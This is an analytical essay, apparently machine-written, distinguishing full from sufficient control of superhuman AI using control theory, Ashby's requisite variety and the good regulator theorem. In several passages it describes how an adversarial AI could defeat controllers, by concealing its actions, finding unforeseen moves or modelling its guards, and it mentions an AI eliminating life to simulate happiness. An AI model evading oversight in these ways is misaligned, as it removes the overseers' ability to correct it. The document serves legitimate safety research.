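# Full control and sufficient control in arguments about supervising superhuman AI

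## What full control and sufficient control mean

The AI control problem is the question of how people can stay in charge of machines more capable than themselves. It is most acute for superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Many researchers conclude that people cannot stay in charge. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) concludes that less intelligent agents "cannot permanently control" more intelligent ones, and that the search for a safe design will fail because no such design exists.

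Whether that is true depends on what "control" means. Suppose a brilliant trader works at a bank where a guard watches the vault. The guard cannot predict her deals and would not understand them if she explained them, but the vault opens only when two people turn two keys together, and he holds one of the keys. He has no control over her if control means deciding what she buys and sells, but he does if it means keeping her from entering the vault alone, as long as the lock is sound and he keeps his key. She may try to charm the key out of him or look for a weak spot in the wall, and her intelligence will help her with both. How much it helps depends on the keys, guards and walls, and very little on whether he understands the bond market.

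### Controllers, states and outcomes

The controller is the party that tries to determine what happens, and it may be a person, a program or a device. The controlled system is the party whose behaviour the controller tries to determine. A state is the condition of the system and its surroundings at a given moment. An action is anything the system does that changes the state. An outcome is a feature of the result that somebody cares about, such as whether the vault is open at midnight. Many courses of action can lead to the same outcome. The trader can spend her day in countless ways that all leave the vault shut, and a controller who cares only about the vault does not need to tell them apart.

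The boundary of a system is partly a matter of choice. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes an automated factory line that ends with human quality control. One can treat the line and the inspection as two separate systems, or as a single system that contains its own check. The same is true of an AI model and a filter on its outputs. A claim that "the AI" is beyond control may be true of the bare model but false of the model together with the devices around it.

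In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides control methods into capability control and motivation selection. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* gives examples of both. Capability control restricts what an AI can do, whatever its goals. Operators may withhold access to the internet or to machinery, install an off switch, or keep the computer in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. A completely isolated AI is of little use, but any remaining channel gives it a chance to evade control. Motivation selection shapes an AI's goals so that it avoids harm of its own accord, but a badly chosen goal can be dangerous. An AI with the goal of maximising human happiness might eliminate all life and simulate endless happiness instead, because that is more efficient.

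Capability control and motivation selection can each be used to seek either the modest or the ambitious kind of control. The guard's key is a case of capability control, and a trader whom the bank hired for her honesty is, loosely, a case of motivation selection. Designers who use motivation selection may try to give an AI values that produce the right act in every situation. They may also try for one narrow disposition, such as corrigibility, which is an AI's readiness to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. An argument that human values are too complex to write down is a reason to doubt the first project but may not apply to the second.

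### Two notions and four parameters

Full control is the ability to determine every state or action of the controlled system in every situation. Sufficient control is the ability to keep a stated set of outcomes, called the target outcomes, within stated bounds, whatever else the system does.

A thermostat shows the difference between full and sufficient control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an office whose temperature has to stay within two degrees of 20°C. The owner needs an accurate thermometer and heating or cooling strong enough to counteract the weather. Nobody has to predict the weather, decide who opens a window or determine how the air moves through the room.

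Let *S* be the set of all states that the system and its surroundings can be in. Full control means that the controller can make the system follow any course through *S* that is physically possible for it. Sufficient control is defined relative to a set *G* of acceptable states, a class *B* of behaviours that the system may show, a period *T* and a tolerated probability of failure *ε*. The controller has sufficient control if, for every behaviour in *B*, the state stays inside *G* throughout *T* with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*. An outcome such as "the system stops when told to" also fits this form if the state includes the time since the order and *G* excludes every state in which ten seconds have passed and the system is still running.

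With the other terms held equal, full control includes sufficient control, because a controller who can settle everything can settle the items on any list. The reverse does not hold. A proof that nobody can have full control over a superintelligence therefore does not rule out sufficient control. But a proof that sufficient control is impossible, even for one modest list, would also rule out full control.

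The four letters stand for the parameters that a claim of sufficient control must specify: which outcomes are controlled, against which behaviour of the system, for how long, and how reliably.

The list of outcomes needs to be chosen carefully, because an outcome that takes few words to state can be broad in scope. "The vault stays shut" concerns one door, but almost any deal the trader makes could bear on "The trader never harms a customer", so a guard who undertook to secure that outcome would have to understand her whole business. Including such broad outcomes makes sufficient control more like full control. Shutdown and access to a particular resource are narrow, like the vault door. Irreversible acts, after which the earlier situation can no longer be reached, vary in scope. Sometimes an act obviously cannot be undone, but sometimes that depends on a good deal of the surrounding world.

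Control also depends on how the system would behave. A trader with no interest in the vault leaves it shut whether or not a guard is there. Chin and colleagues would call this a foregone conclusion and do not count it as control. The guard has control only if the door would stay shut when the trader wanted it open, and it matters whether she would lean on the handle by mistake or plan for a month. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems that limit what AI or its makers can do, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) note that safety researchers look for worst-case guarantees and assume an ideal adversary. In his own paper, Yampolskiy takes the hardest opponent he considers likely, a superintelligence that keeps redesigning itself to become more capable, and leaves easier cases to future work. That choice is defensible, but his conclusion is therefore about that opponent.

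How reliable an arrangement needs to be depends on how long it has to last. If the vault arrangement has a one in a thousand chance of failing each day, independently of other days, the chance of a whole year without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 365, or about 69 per cent. Over ten years it is below 3 per cent. An arrangement that is good enough for a night shift may therefore be useless for a decade. Over an unlimited period, the chance of never failing stays above zero only if the daily risk shrinks fast enough for the sum of all the daily risks to be finite. Control "forever" is therefore a severe demand on any arrangement, including those by which people control other people.

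Reliability also needs evidence. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) remark in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on the institutions around AI, that an authority to stop a system "is a claim, not a fact" if nobody has ever used or tested that authority.

A complete statement of sufficient control might be: "For the next twelve months, with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, this system will halt within ten seconds of being ordered to, even if it tries to avoid halting." Such statements are rare. Authors more often write that people can or cannot control advanced AI, and readers have to infer the parameters from the argument.

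### Scope and certainty

Scope is how much of the system's behaviour the controller determines, and certainty is how surely it does so. Either can vary while the other stays fixed, as in the bank example. Sufficient control is therefore not just full control with a margin of error, even though reliability is one of the parameters.

| Scope | Guaranteed | Probable |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (full control) | The bank settles every deal the trader makes, without exception | The bank settles every deal the trader makes, apart from rare lapses |
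| A short list (sufficient control) | The vault never opens without the second key, whatever anyone tries | The vault stays shut without the second key in nearly every attempt |

Moving right in the table means accepting some failures, and moving down means caring about fewer things. Haider argues that complete control is impossible and recommends approximations with a small but non-zero error rate. That is a move to the right, and it leaves open how much the approximation should cover. Haider relies on a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no program can decide, for every possible AI, whether it will harm people. That proof belongs in the lower left cell because it rules out a guarantee about one outcome.

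The words "full" and "sufficient" mark only the difference between the rows. They leave out certainty because an argument that only rules out a guarantee applies to lifts and bridges as much as to AI. Yampolskiy himself quotes a statement from an engineering text that nothing human-made has ever proved incapable of failing. The arguments specific to superior intelligence concern what a weaker party can determine at all, which is a matter of scope. Yampolskiy also believes that partial control is insufficient in most cases, but that is a claim about how much safety humanity needs, and it requires separate support.

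### How the literature defines control

Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it abides by safety requirements under all possible scenarios. Full prediction covers everything the system does, but it is in one respect weaker than full control, because people can predict events they cannot change, such as eclipses. Adherence to safety requirements concerns a list, so it has the form of sufficient control, though it must hold with complete reliability across the system's full range of behaviour. Complete control needs both, so an argument can show that it is impossible by ruling out either one. Knowing only that complete control is impossible therefore does not tell a reader whether the safety requirements cannot be met or only that full prediction cannot be achieved.

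Yampolskiy's paper uses "control" in several senses. He writes in the abstract that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". In the discussion he explains complete control as the power to set every relevant aspect of an intelligence precisely, such as fixing its performance at an IQ of 70–80 or of 160–170, removing its ability to drive or to remember faces, and choosing its moral code and final goals. Hardly any employer or government has this kind of control over anyone. Yet in the same passage he treats the final say over what the system does or does not do as the most important part of being in control. That may be no more than a veto, which is what the guard has. The paper's central proof concerns whether safety and control can go together "with 100% certainty". His closing claim is that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. The paper thus uses evidence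 against full scope, certainty and unlimited duration to support a claim that mentions only duration.

The ambiguity predates the paper. Yampolskiy collects more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related terms from other authors. In one, the question is how machines of any degree of intelligence can remain "strictly under human control". In another, it is by what principles people can "maintain sufficient control, indefinitely," over entities more intelligent than they are. These are different questions, but he does not distinguish strict control from sufficient control when he draws his own definition from the list.

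He separates four types of control and illustrates them with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and pulls over at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger is probably looking for a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

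The four types differ in who interprets the order and how much latitude they have. None of them is full control, because even a car that follows the order literally has to work out how hard to brake. Whether they give sufficient control depends on the target outcome. If the car has to stop within five minutes of the order, the first two types will normally ensure that. The third will do so only if a rest stop is near, and the fourth will not, because the car acts on its own judgement. If the target outcome is that nobody in the car is harmed, explicit control does badly, because it stops the car in moving traffic. Yampolskiy sees the series as a trade-off in which people gain safety by giving up control, so that no type guarantees both. This argument is plausible for an AI that must either follow orders in general or look after people in general. It is less clearly plausible for an AI that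 only has to achieve a short list of target outcomes, because the list may require only a limited amount of control and a limited amount of safety.

The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy contains the most abstract definition. Control of system A over system B means that A can influence B to achieve A's "desired subset of state space". This definition covers both full and sufficient control, depending on the size of the subset. If the subset contains a single state, A has to determine every detail of that state, but if it contains every state in which the vault is shut, A only has to ensure that the vault is shut. The survey also uses a distinction from control theory, the mathematical study of how to steer machines and other changing systems. State controllability extends to a system's inner states, while output controllability covers only its outputs. The survey says that people usually want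 output controllability, but that it is not enough for safety because people often make unsafe choices themselves. Its table of impossibility results lists the uncontrollability of AI as proven only "under degenerate conditions" and without full rigour, which is much more cautious than the conclusion of Yampolskiy's paper a year later.

The EA Forum page *Limits to Control*, which sets out a research programme of that name, uses the same wording and specifies most of the parameters. The outcome is that the conditions around us stay within the range humans need to survive, which the page calls a minimum-threshold definition of safety. The system is a "fully autonomous AI", an assembly of artificial parts that keeps learning and maintains itself without needing humans or other organic life. The duration is perpetuity in theory and hundreds of years in practice. An impossibility result in these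 terms would rule out sufficient control, which is the programme's aim, since it looks for dynamics that "cannot be sufficiently controlled". Such a result would be serious, but it would have little bearing on control over a shorter period, or over an AI that still depends on people for its power and spare parts.

The page also states that to engineer control, one must detect, model and simulate the AI's effects internally in order to correct them externally. This is a premise about how control is achieved, and it doesn't hold for every kind of control, since a vault door works without simulating anyone. Depending on how many effects one has to track, the requirement may bring back something close to full prediction.

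Manheim and Homewood start from regulation, where laws and standards call for "human oversight" without settling what it means. They use "control" for measures that operate beforehand or in real time to prevent failures, and "oversight" for measures that operate afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect and repair failures and improve incentives. Their definition of control draws on an older one from the literature on company boards, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A guard with a key exercises control, while an auditor who reviews a trader's deals the next morning exercises oversight. An auditor may be enough when a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, but an audit comes too late when nobody can reverse the act.

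The formula about boards does not require the controller to determine everything, and Manheim and Homewood's examples are cases of sufficient control: automatic flight guidance that pilots may use only at certain altitudes and speeds and in certain weather, medical infusion pumps with dose ranges, and industrial robots in safety cages. The cage confines the robot's movements without directing them. People also monitor all three systems, but they can miss a failure when they are tired or inattentive.

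Manheim and Homewood do not regard sufficient control as easy, however. Someone must either define the limits in advance or judge in real time what is allowed. If no human is watching, the designers need a formal description of every relevant system and of every scenario in which the limits apply. Engineers routinely have such a description for a fuel injection pump, but nobody has one yet for a general AI with an open range of action. Manheim and Homewood think it is far from clear that anyone will ever control frontier AI robustly. Their doubt is about sufficient control, so pointing out that full control is a stronger notion does not answer it.

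Chin and colleagues define control from the controller's side, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. The controller doesn't have to manage every detail. In their example, a delivery company sets the route and schedule, each driver handles the driving, and the parcels arrive on time. Their definition adds to sufficient control the requirement that the controller be able to choose and revise the target outcomes as well as secure them. They also argue that control comes in degrees, and that one must always specify who has it and at what level.

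They also observe that most writers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain the AI itself, while people ultimately care about other things, such as a reliable supply of food. People might keep that supply without direct control over AI systems, or lose it through disruption alone, without any AI taking control of anything. A target outcome on the list can therefore be about the AI (it stops when told to) or about the world (the food arrives), and achieving one kind doesn't guarantee the other.

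Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system, from institutional control, which concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. The technical means to stop a system are useless if the people who hold them would never dare to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues also define control in the sufficient sense, as a working capacity to notice that something is seriously wrong, dispute the decision, and block, halt or limit what follows from it within the time left for changing the outcome. If a decision cannot be reversed, that time ends before the decision takes effect. People may have this capacity even if they cannot predict what the AI will do next.

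Some people who run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, talk about control in the same restricted way. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compared discussions in two online communities. Members of r/openclaw were mainly concerned with permissions, resource limits, containing failures and preventing unintended or irreversible actions. Discussions in r/moltbook were about trust, attribution and responsibility, which are separate from both full and sufficient control.

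Because usage varies so much, the word "uncontrollable" in a conclusion does not show which kind of control is being denied. Readers have to check which kind each impossibility argument's conclusion denies and which kind its premises address, since the two may differ. An argument may start from the premise that nobody can predict every action of a superior mind and conclude that nobody can control it. The premise bears on full control, but the conclusion, taken literally, also denies sufficient control. To reach that conclusion, the argument needs another premise, such as that a controller must predict everything to keep even one outcome within bounds. That premise is false in the case of the guard and the vault. For a superintelligence, it may be true of some outcomes and false of others, and an argument that leaves it unstated has not shown which.

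## How much capacity a controller needs

The unstated premise may be that a controller must be as complex as whatever it controls. If this held for every outcome, people could not keep even one outcome on a short list within bounds against a superintelligence. Control theory, cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things) and the theory of computation all contain exact results that resemble the premise. These results hold only under certain conditions, which a controller can sometimes avoid by choosing what to control.

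### Steering a state and steering an output

The simplest model in control theory describes a system by a list of *n* numbers, the state *x*. The state changes under its own dynamics and under an input *u* that the controller chooses. What the controller cares about is an output *y*, which depends on the state:

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*,  *y* = *Cx*

Here *x*′ is the rate at which the state changes. The matrix *A* sets how the state variables affect one another, *B* sets how the input acts on the state, and *C* sets how the output depends on the state. The system is state controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. The test is to write the matrices *B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, ..., *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B* side by side and compute the rank, which is the number of independent directions among the columns. The system is state controllable if the rank is *n*. The first block holds the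 directions in which the input changes the state directly, and the later blocks hold the directions it reaches through the system's own dynamics. The system is output controllable if some input can bring the output, rather than the whole state, to any value. The test for this uses *CB*, *CAB*, ..., *CA*ⁿ⁻¹*B*, and the rank only has to equal the number of outputs.

Take a system with three state variables, one input and one output, where *A* has 0, 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, *B* is the column (1, 0, 0) and *C* is the row (1, 0, 0). Written out, the equations are

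*x*₁′ = *u*,  *x*₂′ = *x*₂,  *x*₃′ = 2*x*₃,  *y* = *x*₁

Both *AB* and *A*²*B* are zero, so the first test gives a rank of 1, but state controllability requires 3. The second test gives the row (1, 0, 0), which also has rank 1, and this test requires only 1. Full control is impossible in this model because the controller cannot influence two of the three state variables, but sufficient control over *y* is easy because the controller can set the output to any value.

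However, the two variables that nobody steers keep growing. If both start at 1, then after ten units of time *x*₂ is about 22,000 and *x*₃ is about 485 million. A controller who watches only *y* sees nothing wrong. This growth is harmless only if nobody cares about *x*₂ and *x*₃ and they never affect anything people do care about. Suppose a small leak develops, so that *x*₁′ = *u* + *x*₃. The system still passes the output test with the same matrix as before, but the rank tests assume that inputs can be any size. To hold the output steady, the controller now has to cancel *x*₃, which keeps growing. If *x*₃ starts at 0.001 and the input can never exceed 100, the controller can no longer do this after about 5.8 units of time.

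The output test checks whether a value can be reached, not whether it can be held there. A driver can bring a car to a given point at a given speed, but cannot keep it there while it is moving. Sufficient control usually means keeping an outcome within bounds for a period, so passing the output test is weaker evidence of it than the name suggests.

The model contains no adversary either. The variable *x*₃ would grow the same way if no controller existed. To add an opponent, we can write *x*₁′ = *u* + *w* and let the opponent choose *w*. A controller who sees *w* without delay and can push at least as hard will cancel it. If the opponent can push harder, the output goes wherever the opponent wants. In this equation, the outcome depends on strength and speed, however elaborate the plan behind *w* is. That holds at least until the opponent finds a second way to act on *x*₁, which would change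 the equation.

### The law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the opponent in from the start. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he describes regulation as a game between a disturber, D, and a regulator, R. D chooses a row of a table, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. In a table adapted from one of his, D has five moves and R has four:

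| D's move | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | d | a |
| 2 | a | a | d | d |
| 3 | a | d | a | a |
| 4 | a | d | b | b |
| 5 | b | d | a | d |

R can always get outcome a, because every row contains an a. It can always get d as well. It cannot always get b, since rows 2 and 3 contain none, and it can never get c. The same regulator, facing the same opponent, therefore controls some outcomes and not others. To get a, R can play α against D's first four moves and γ against the fifth, so two responses are enough against five disturbances.

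Ashby excludes tables of this kind because they make R's game too easy to support a general law. He considers only tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if R always gives the same response, every disturbance leads to a different outcome. Suppose the table has *r* rows and *c* columns, and R must pick one entry from each row. R can pick any particular outcome at most *c* times, because it occurs at most once in each column. R picks *r* entries in total, so they must include at least *r*/*c* different outcomes.

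This is the law of requisite variety. Variety is Ashby's measure of how many distinguishable states, disturbances or responses there are, and he usually counts it in logarithms, so that eight possibilities make three bits. The law then reads

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

If a regulator has two responses to eight possible disturbances, at least four outcomes remain. In bits, that is three minus one, or two. For example, the first response might turn each disturbance into the outcome with the same number, while the second swaps those outcomes in pairs, 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and 7 with 8. Using the first response against odd-numbered disturbances and the second against even-numbered ones leaves outcomes 1, 3, 5 and 7, and no other strategy leaves fewer than four.

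A second version of the law uses probabilities and accounts for what R knows. In modern terms, the uncertainty about the outcome is at least the uncertainty about the disturbance minus the information R's responses carry about the disturbance. If R can't tell which of eight equally likely disturbances has occurred, having eight responses does not help, and all three bits of uncertainty remain. An AI that conceals what it is doing can therefore lower its controller's effective capacity without reducing the number of responses available to the controller.

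Suppose the regulator in the eight-by-two example has a third response, "disconnect", which sends every disturbance to the single outcome "off". With three responses, the law gives a minimum of 8/3, so at least three outcomes should remain. But a regulator that always disconnects is left with one, and it doesn't need to know which disturbance it is facing. The bound doesn't apply here because the law assumes that no outcome repeats within a column, and the new column contains "off" eight times.

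Disconnecting the system also ends its useful actions. People who want its work must leave it connected some of the time and decide when to stop it. That decision has only two possible results, so in Ashby's terms it takes one bit, but making it well may take a great deal of knowledge. Ashby's law covers only the number of available responses, not the difficulty of choosing the right one. "Off" is also a single outcome only for what happens after disconnection, so if the system has already sent money abroad, the money stays there.

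Ashby has a version of the law for tables with repeats. If every outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, R can pick it up to *kc* times, and the bound becomes

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses) − log *k*

The Finnish systems theorist Arvid Aulin later named a term of this kind "buffering", and it is now a standard part of the law. Buffering is any reduction in variety that happens without an active response from the regulator. If the eight disturbances fall into two groups of four, and those in each group have the same effect, buffering removes two bits. The two responses remove the third bit, so a single outcome is possible. For "disconnect", *k* is 8 and buffering removes all three bits.

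Ashby illustrates the difference with a tortoise and a fencer. The tortoise's shell reduces blows, bites and knocks of every sort to a negligible disturbance of the tissue underneath, whereas a fencer without armour has to watch his opponent and meet each thrust with the right parry. The law without buffering applies to controllers that, like the fencer, must match their response to each threat. A vault wall works like the shell, because it stops many different break-in plans without anyone having to think of a response to each one.

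People often quote a stronger form of the law, in which the controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances. Heylighen and Joslyn point out in *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web) that this form ignores buffering and does not hold in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons. It has only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movement, yet it normally copes with a complicated environment. The example is only mildly encouraging for AI, because the bacterium's environment does not work against it deliberately, as a superhuman AI might work against its controller.

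### Requisite variety and human control of AI

Ashby expected the law to matter most where a small regulator faces a very large system, and he returned to this in a 1958 paper, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*. In the book he argues that a regulator with a fixed capacity has an absolute limit, however its insides are rearranged, so an economist or an ecologist may have to choose which part of a system to regulate. He also applies the law to dictators, arguing that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, came to "just 1 man-power, and no more". This is reasonable as a statement about full control, since one man cannot settle what tens of millions of people do all day. But one man's order was enough to start a war, so we can infer little about which outcomes someone can bring about from a limit on how much he can regulate.

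Some writers on AI safety use the law to dispute that people can keep control of advanced AI. In one version of the argument, people supervise an AI that reports honestly and asks for guidance whenever it is unsure. As the system grows, it raises more questions, but people think no faster. Eventually they cannot answer fast enough, and they lose control even though the AI tries to keep them in control. The argument allows that people might keep control if they enhanced their own minds, if the number of important questions stayed constant while everything else grew, or if the AI only ever needed a finite amount of instruction.

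Others in the same online discussions have asked why a bound on the number of outcomes in a game implies a limit on human control. Presumably the human is the regulator and the AI the disturber, but that leaves the link between capability and variety unexplained. One answer relies on Ashby's remark that a regulator can do no more than its capacity as a communication channel allows. On this view, advanced AIs would create a great many disturbances, and people could correct only as many as their channel can carry.

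In an exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits per letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, a little under 6 per cent of the enemy's ten million, and cannot completely regulate their manoeuvres. If he only has to hold one bridge, though, he needs to know whether anyone is approaching it, and for most of the day that takes a handful of bits. Limited channel capacity is thus a strong argument against hoping to supervise everything an AI does. If the supervisor only needs to control a short list of target outcomes, the argument's strength depends on how many of the AI's acts affect those outcomes.

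Capability and variety are also less closely linked than the argument requires. Two chess players have roughly the same number of moves available, yet a strong player beats a weak one nearly every time. Requisite variety is therefore not sufficient for control, and a person with as many responses as an AI might still lose to it. Even superior variety does not guarantee control. Mick Ashby, in *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, says it overstates the law to claim that the part of a system with the most variety will control it. He gives the example of an inflexible and unintelligent robber who improves his chances by carrying a knife or a gun. His rough measure of effectiveness multiplies variety by truth, predictability, intelligence and influence, so the product is close to zero if any factor is. He calls the formula a pseudo-metric and offers no derivation for it, but the robber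 example does not depend on it.

Chin and colleagues count requisite variety as one of four conditions for being in control. The others are the ability to set goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and subsystems whose goals are in line with those of the whole. They use "variety" broadly to cover how much physical power a controller has to intervene and how often it can do so, so a controller can fall short by reacting slowly or having limited reach. The condition is hard to dispute in this broad sense, but one can no longer check it by counting rows and columns.

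Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls requisite variety "a limited tautology" and warns that people who take it for an empirical truth may miss options when they design controllers. Ashby would have accepted part of this. He wrote that the law does not depend on experiment and is mainly a statement about which arrangements are possible in a rectangular table, so nobody can refute it by building a better machine. Whether it applies to a given AI and outcome depends on what the table contains, which is an empirical question about walls, wires and permissions.

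People do not have to supply every response themselves. In another of Ashby's examples, one of three things disturbs a water bath each minute: a draught, sunshine or the addition of a cold object. Over 400 minutes the disturbances can form 3⁴⁰⁰ different sequences, a number with 191 digits, and full regulation requires as many sequences of responses. A machine with three rules can produce them all, so the designer supplies the rules once and need not intervene again. This works because the same few disturbances keep recurring. Ashby calls such a regularity a constraint and says that, for a regulator of fixed capacity, discovering one may make an impossible regulation possible.

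A capable AI could avoid being regular in this way, which gives the argument from variety some force. In the five-row table, a regulator that always plays α is safe as long as D never plays 5. If D is the weather, a thousand days without a 5 are decent evidence that the next day will be safe too. If D is an intelligent opponent that wants outcome b, it will look for row 5, and a more intelligent one will probably find it sooner. It may also find a row that the people who drew the table left out. In that case, one unforeseen move defeats the regulator, and the total number of moves on each side hardly matters.

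### How detailed a model a regulator needs

A related claim is that a controller must contain a model of what it controls, which seems to imply that a human controller would have to understand a superintelligence. People who make this claim usually cite the good regulator theorem from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). In one of their examples, an airport, the system's events, *S*, include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, and the regulator's events, *R*, take place in the control tower. Together, *S* and *R* determine an outcome, *Z*. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of *Z*, which is low when the outcomes vary little. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator acts according to a mapping from *S* to *R*, so it has one definite response to each state of the system.

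The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state of the system an optimal regulator sometimes chooses one response and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which would lower its entropy. But an optimal regulator has already made the entropy as low as possible, so all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. One can then keep one response for each state and drop the rest without changing the outcomes, which leaves a mapping from states to responses.

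Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model, but it is one only in a weak sense, because it may send every state to the same response. If a system has a "disconnect" button, a regulator that always presses it reduces the entropy of the outcome to zero, and no regulator could be simpler. By the theorem's standard, this regulator is a model of the system, even if the system is a superintelligence. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since an airport where every aircraft crashes also has low entropy in its outcomes. Conant and Ashby mention another measure, whether outcomes fall within a set of good ones, which is much closer to sufficient control, but they do not use it in the proof.

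The AI safety researcher John Wentworth makes a similar complaint in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He argues that the original theorem shows only that the regulator's response depends on the system's state in a definite way, which falls well short of an internal model. To get a stronger result, he changes the task so that the regulator must store a summary of data about the system before it learns which of many games it will have to play. If the games are varied enough, the summary must keep everything in the data that bears on the system's state. The regulator therefore needs a proper model because it must be ready for many different goals. If it knew its one goal in advance, it could discard most of the data.

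The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published in 1976, is a more precise result from control engineering. It applies to linear regulators that use feedback from the error, which is the gap between the actual and desired output. To reduce the error to exactly zero in the long run, and to keep doing so when the system's parameters change slightly, such a regulator must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

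The copy can be very small. Let *x* be the error, *u* the regulator's correction and *w* a steady push of unknown strength, so that *x*′ = *u* + *w*. A regulator that pushes back in proportion to the error, with *u* = −*kx*, settles at an error of *w*/*k*. To remove the error it needs a memory cell, *z*, that adds up past errors, with *u* = −*kx* − *z*. The system then comes to rest only when *x* is zero and *z* equals *w*. The memory cell is the internal model, and it represents only that the push is constant. If the push rises and falls in a regular wave, the regulator needs an oscillator with the same frequency, which takes two numbers. A car's cruise control can therefore handle a steady wind without modeling the weather that causes it, however complicated that weather is. The regulator doesn't need even the memory cell if the error only has to stay within a bound. When *w* never exceeds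 5 and *k* is 10, the proportional regulator settles at an error of at most 0.5, which is enough if an error of 1 is acceptable. However, an opponent who knows which pushes the regulator can absorb will choose a different one, and the principle doesn't help against that.

Ashby also describes a regulator with almost no model. It keeps changing its own state while it receives the signal "bad", and stays as it is when it receives "good". When it is coupled to another system, the pair can come to rest only where the signal is "good", so the regulator acts as a "vetoer" of every other resting state. It only needs to recognise an acceptable state. But the pair may pass through many bad states before it settles, so the method is worthless if a single bad state does permanent damage.

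Any regulator that detects a disturbance only through the error it causes has a milder form of this weakness. As Conant and Ashby observe, a cow's brain reacts to a fall in blood temperature only after the temperature has fallen. Such a regulator uses small errors as warnings of large ones. To prevent a first failure, it needs either a barrier or a way to detect the cause before it takes effect, and detecting the cause requires knowing which causes to look for.

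In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed recent result on how much a capable agent must know. They ask whether an agent can be good at many tasks without having learned how its environment works. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal is a condition for the agent to bring about now, in the next step or eventually, and goals can form sequences. The depth, *n*, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

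They consider agents whose chance of achieving any goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. For every such agent, they show how to work out the transition probabilities from its choices alone. The method is to offer the agent goals of the form "achieve this or achieve that". Since the agent is competent, the alternative it pursues is a clue to which one is likelier to succeed, and many such clues pin down the probabilities. If the true probability is *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

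√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.25 at depth 10, 0.075 at depth 100 and 0.024 at depth 1,000. An agent that can pursue longer plans, or that fails less often, must have learned a more accurate model. Agents with limited goals need only a sparse model of the common transitions and may know almost nothing about rare ones. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal at goals about the next step but has no competence beyond it, its choices do not determine the probabilities to any useful degree. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but it can know that without knowing the probabilities.

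If one treats the controller as the agent and the AI as part of its environment, the theorem supports the distinction between full and sufficient control. To steer the AI through any long series of states, a controller has to learn in detail how the AI behaves, but a controller with a few narrow goals may need to learn much less. The theorem doesn't settle how much less because of its assumptions. It assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, but an AI that keeps learning changes them unless everything it learns counts as part of the state. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes irreversible acts. Finally, it covers only goals of bringing something about, whereas many target outcomes are things that must never happen. Rare transitions are a particular worry, because the one event a controller has to prevent may be so rare that a sparse model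 omits it.

The theorem also applies to the AI. If an AI can achieve long and varied goals in a world that contains guards and locks, it has probably learned a good deal about them. The original proof assumes an agent that observes its environment completely and follows a deterministic policy. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the conclusion beyond those assumptions, judging by its title. A controller with a sparse model may therefore face an AI with a rich one. The controller can still have sufficient control, as the examples of the guard and the trader show, but it has a reason to prefer barriers that work even when the AI knows all about them.

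### Emulation and its cost

The most demanding form of the premise is that a controller must be able to emulate the controlled system, reproducing its behaviour step by step. A small machine can emulate a far larger one if it has enough time and enough memory to write down the larger machine's state. People sometimes claim otherwise, but the claim is false in general. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, a single fixed machine that can carry out the computation of any other machine when given its description. Some universal machines have only a handful of internal states and symbols.

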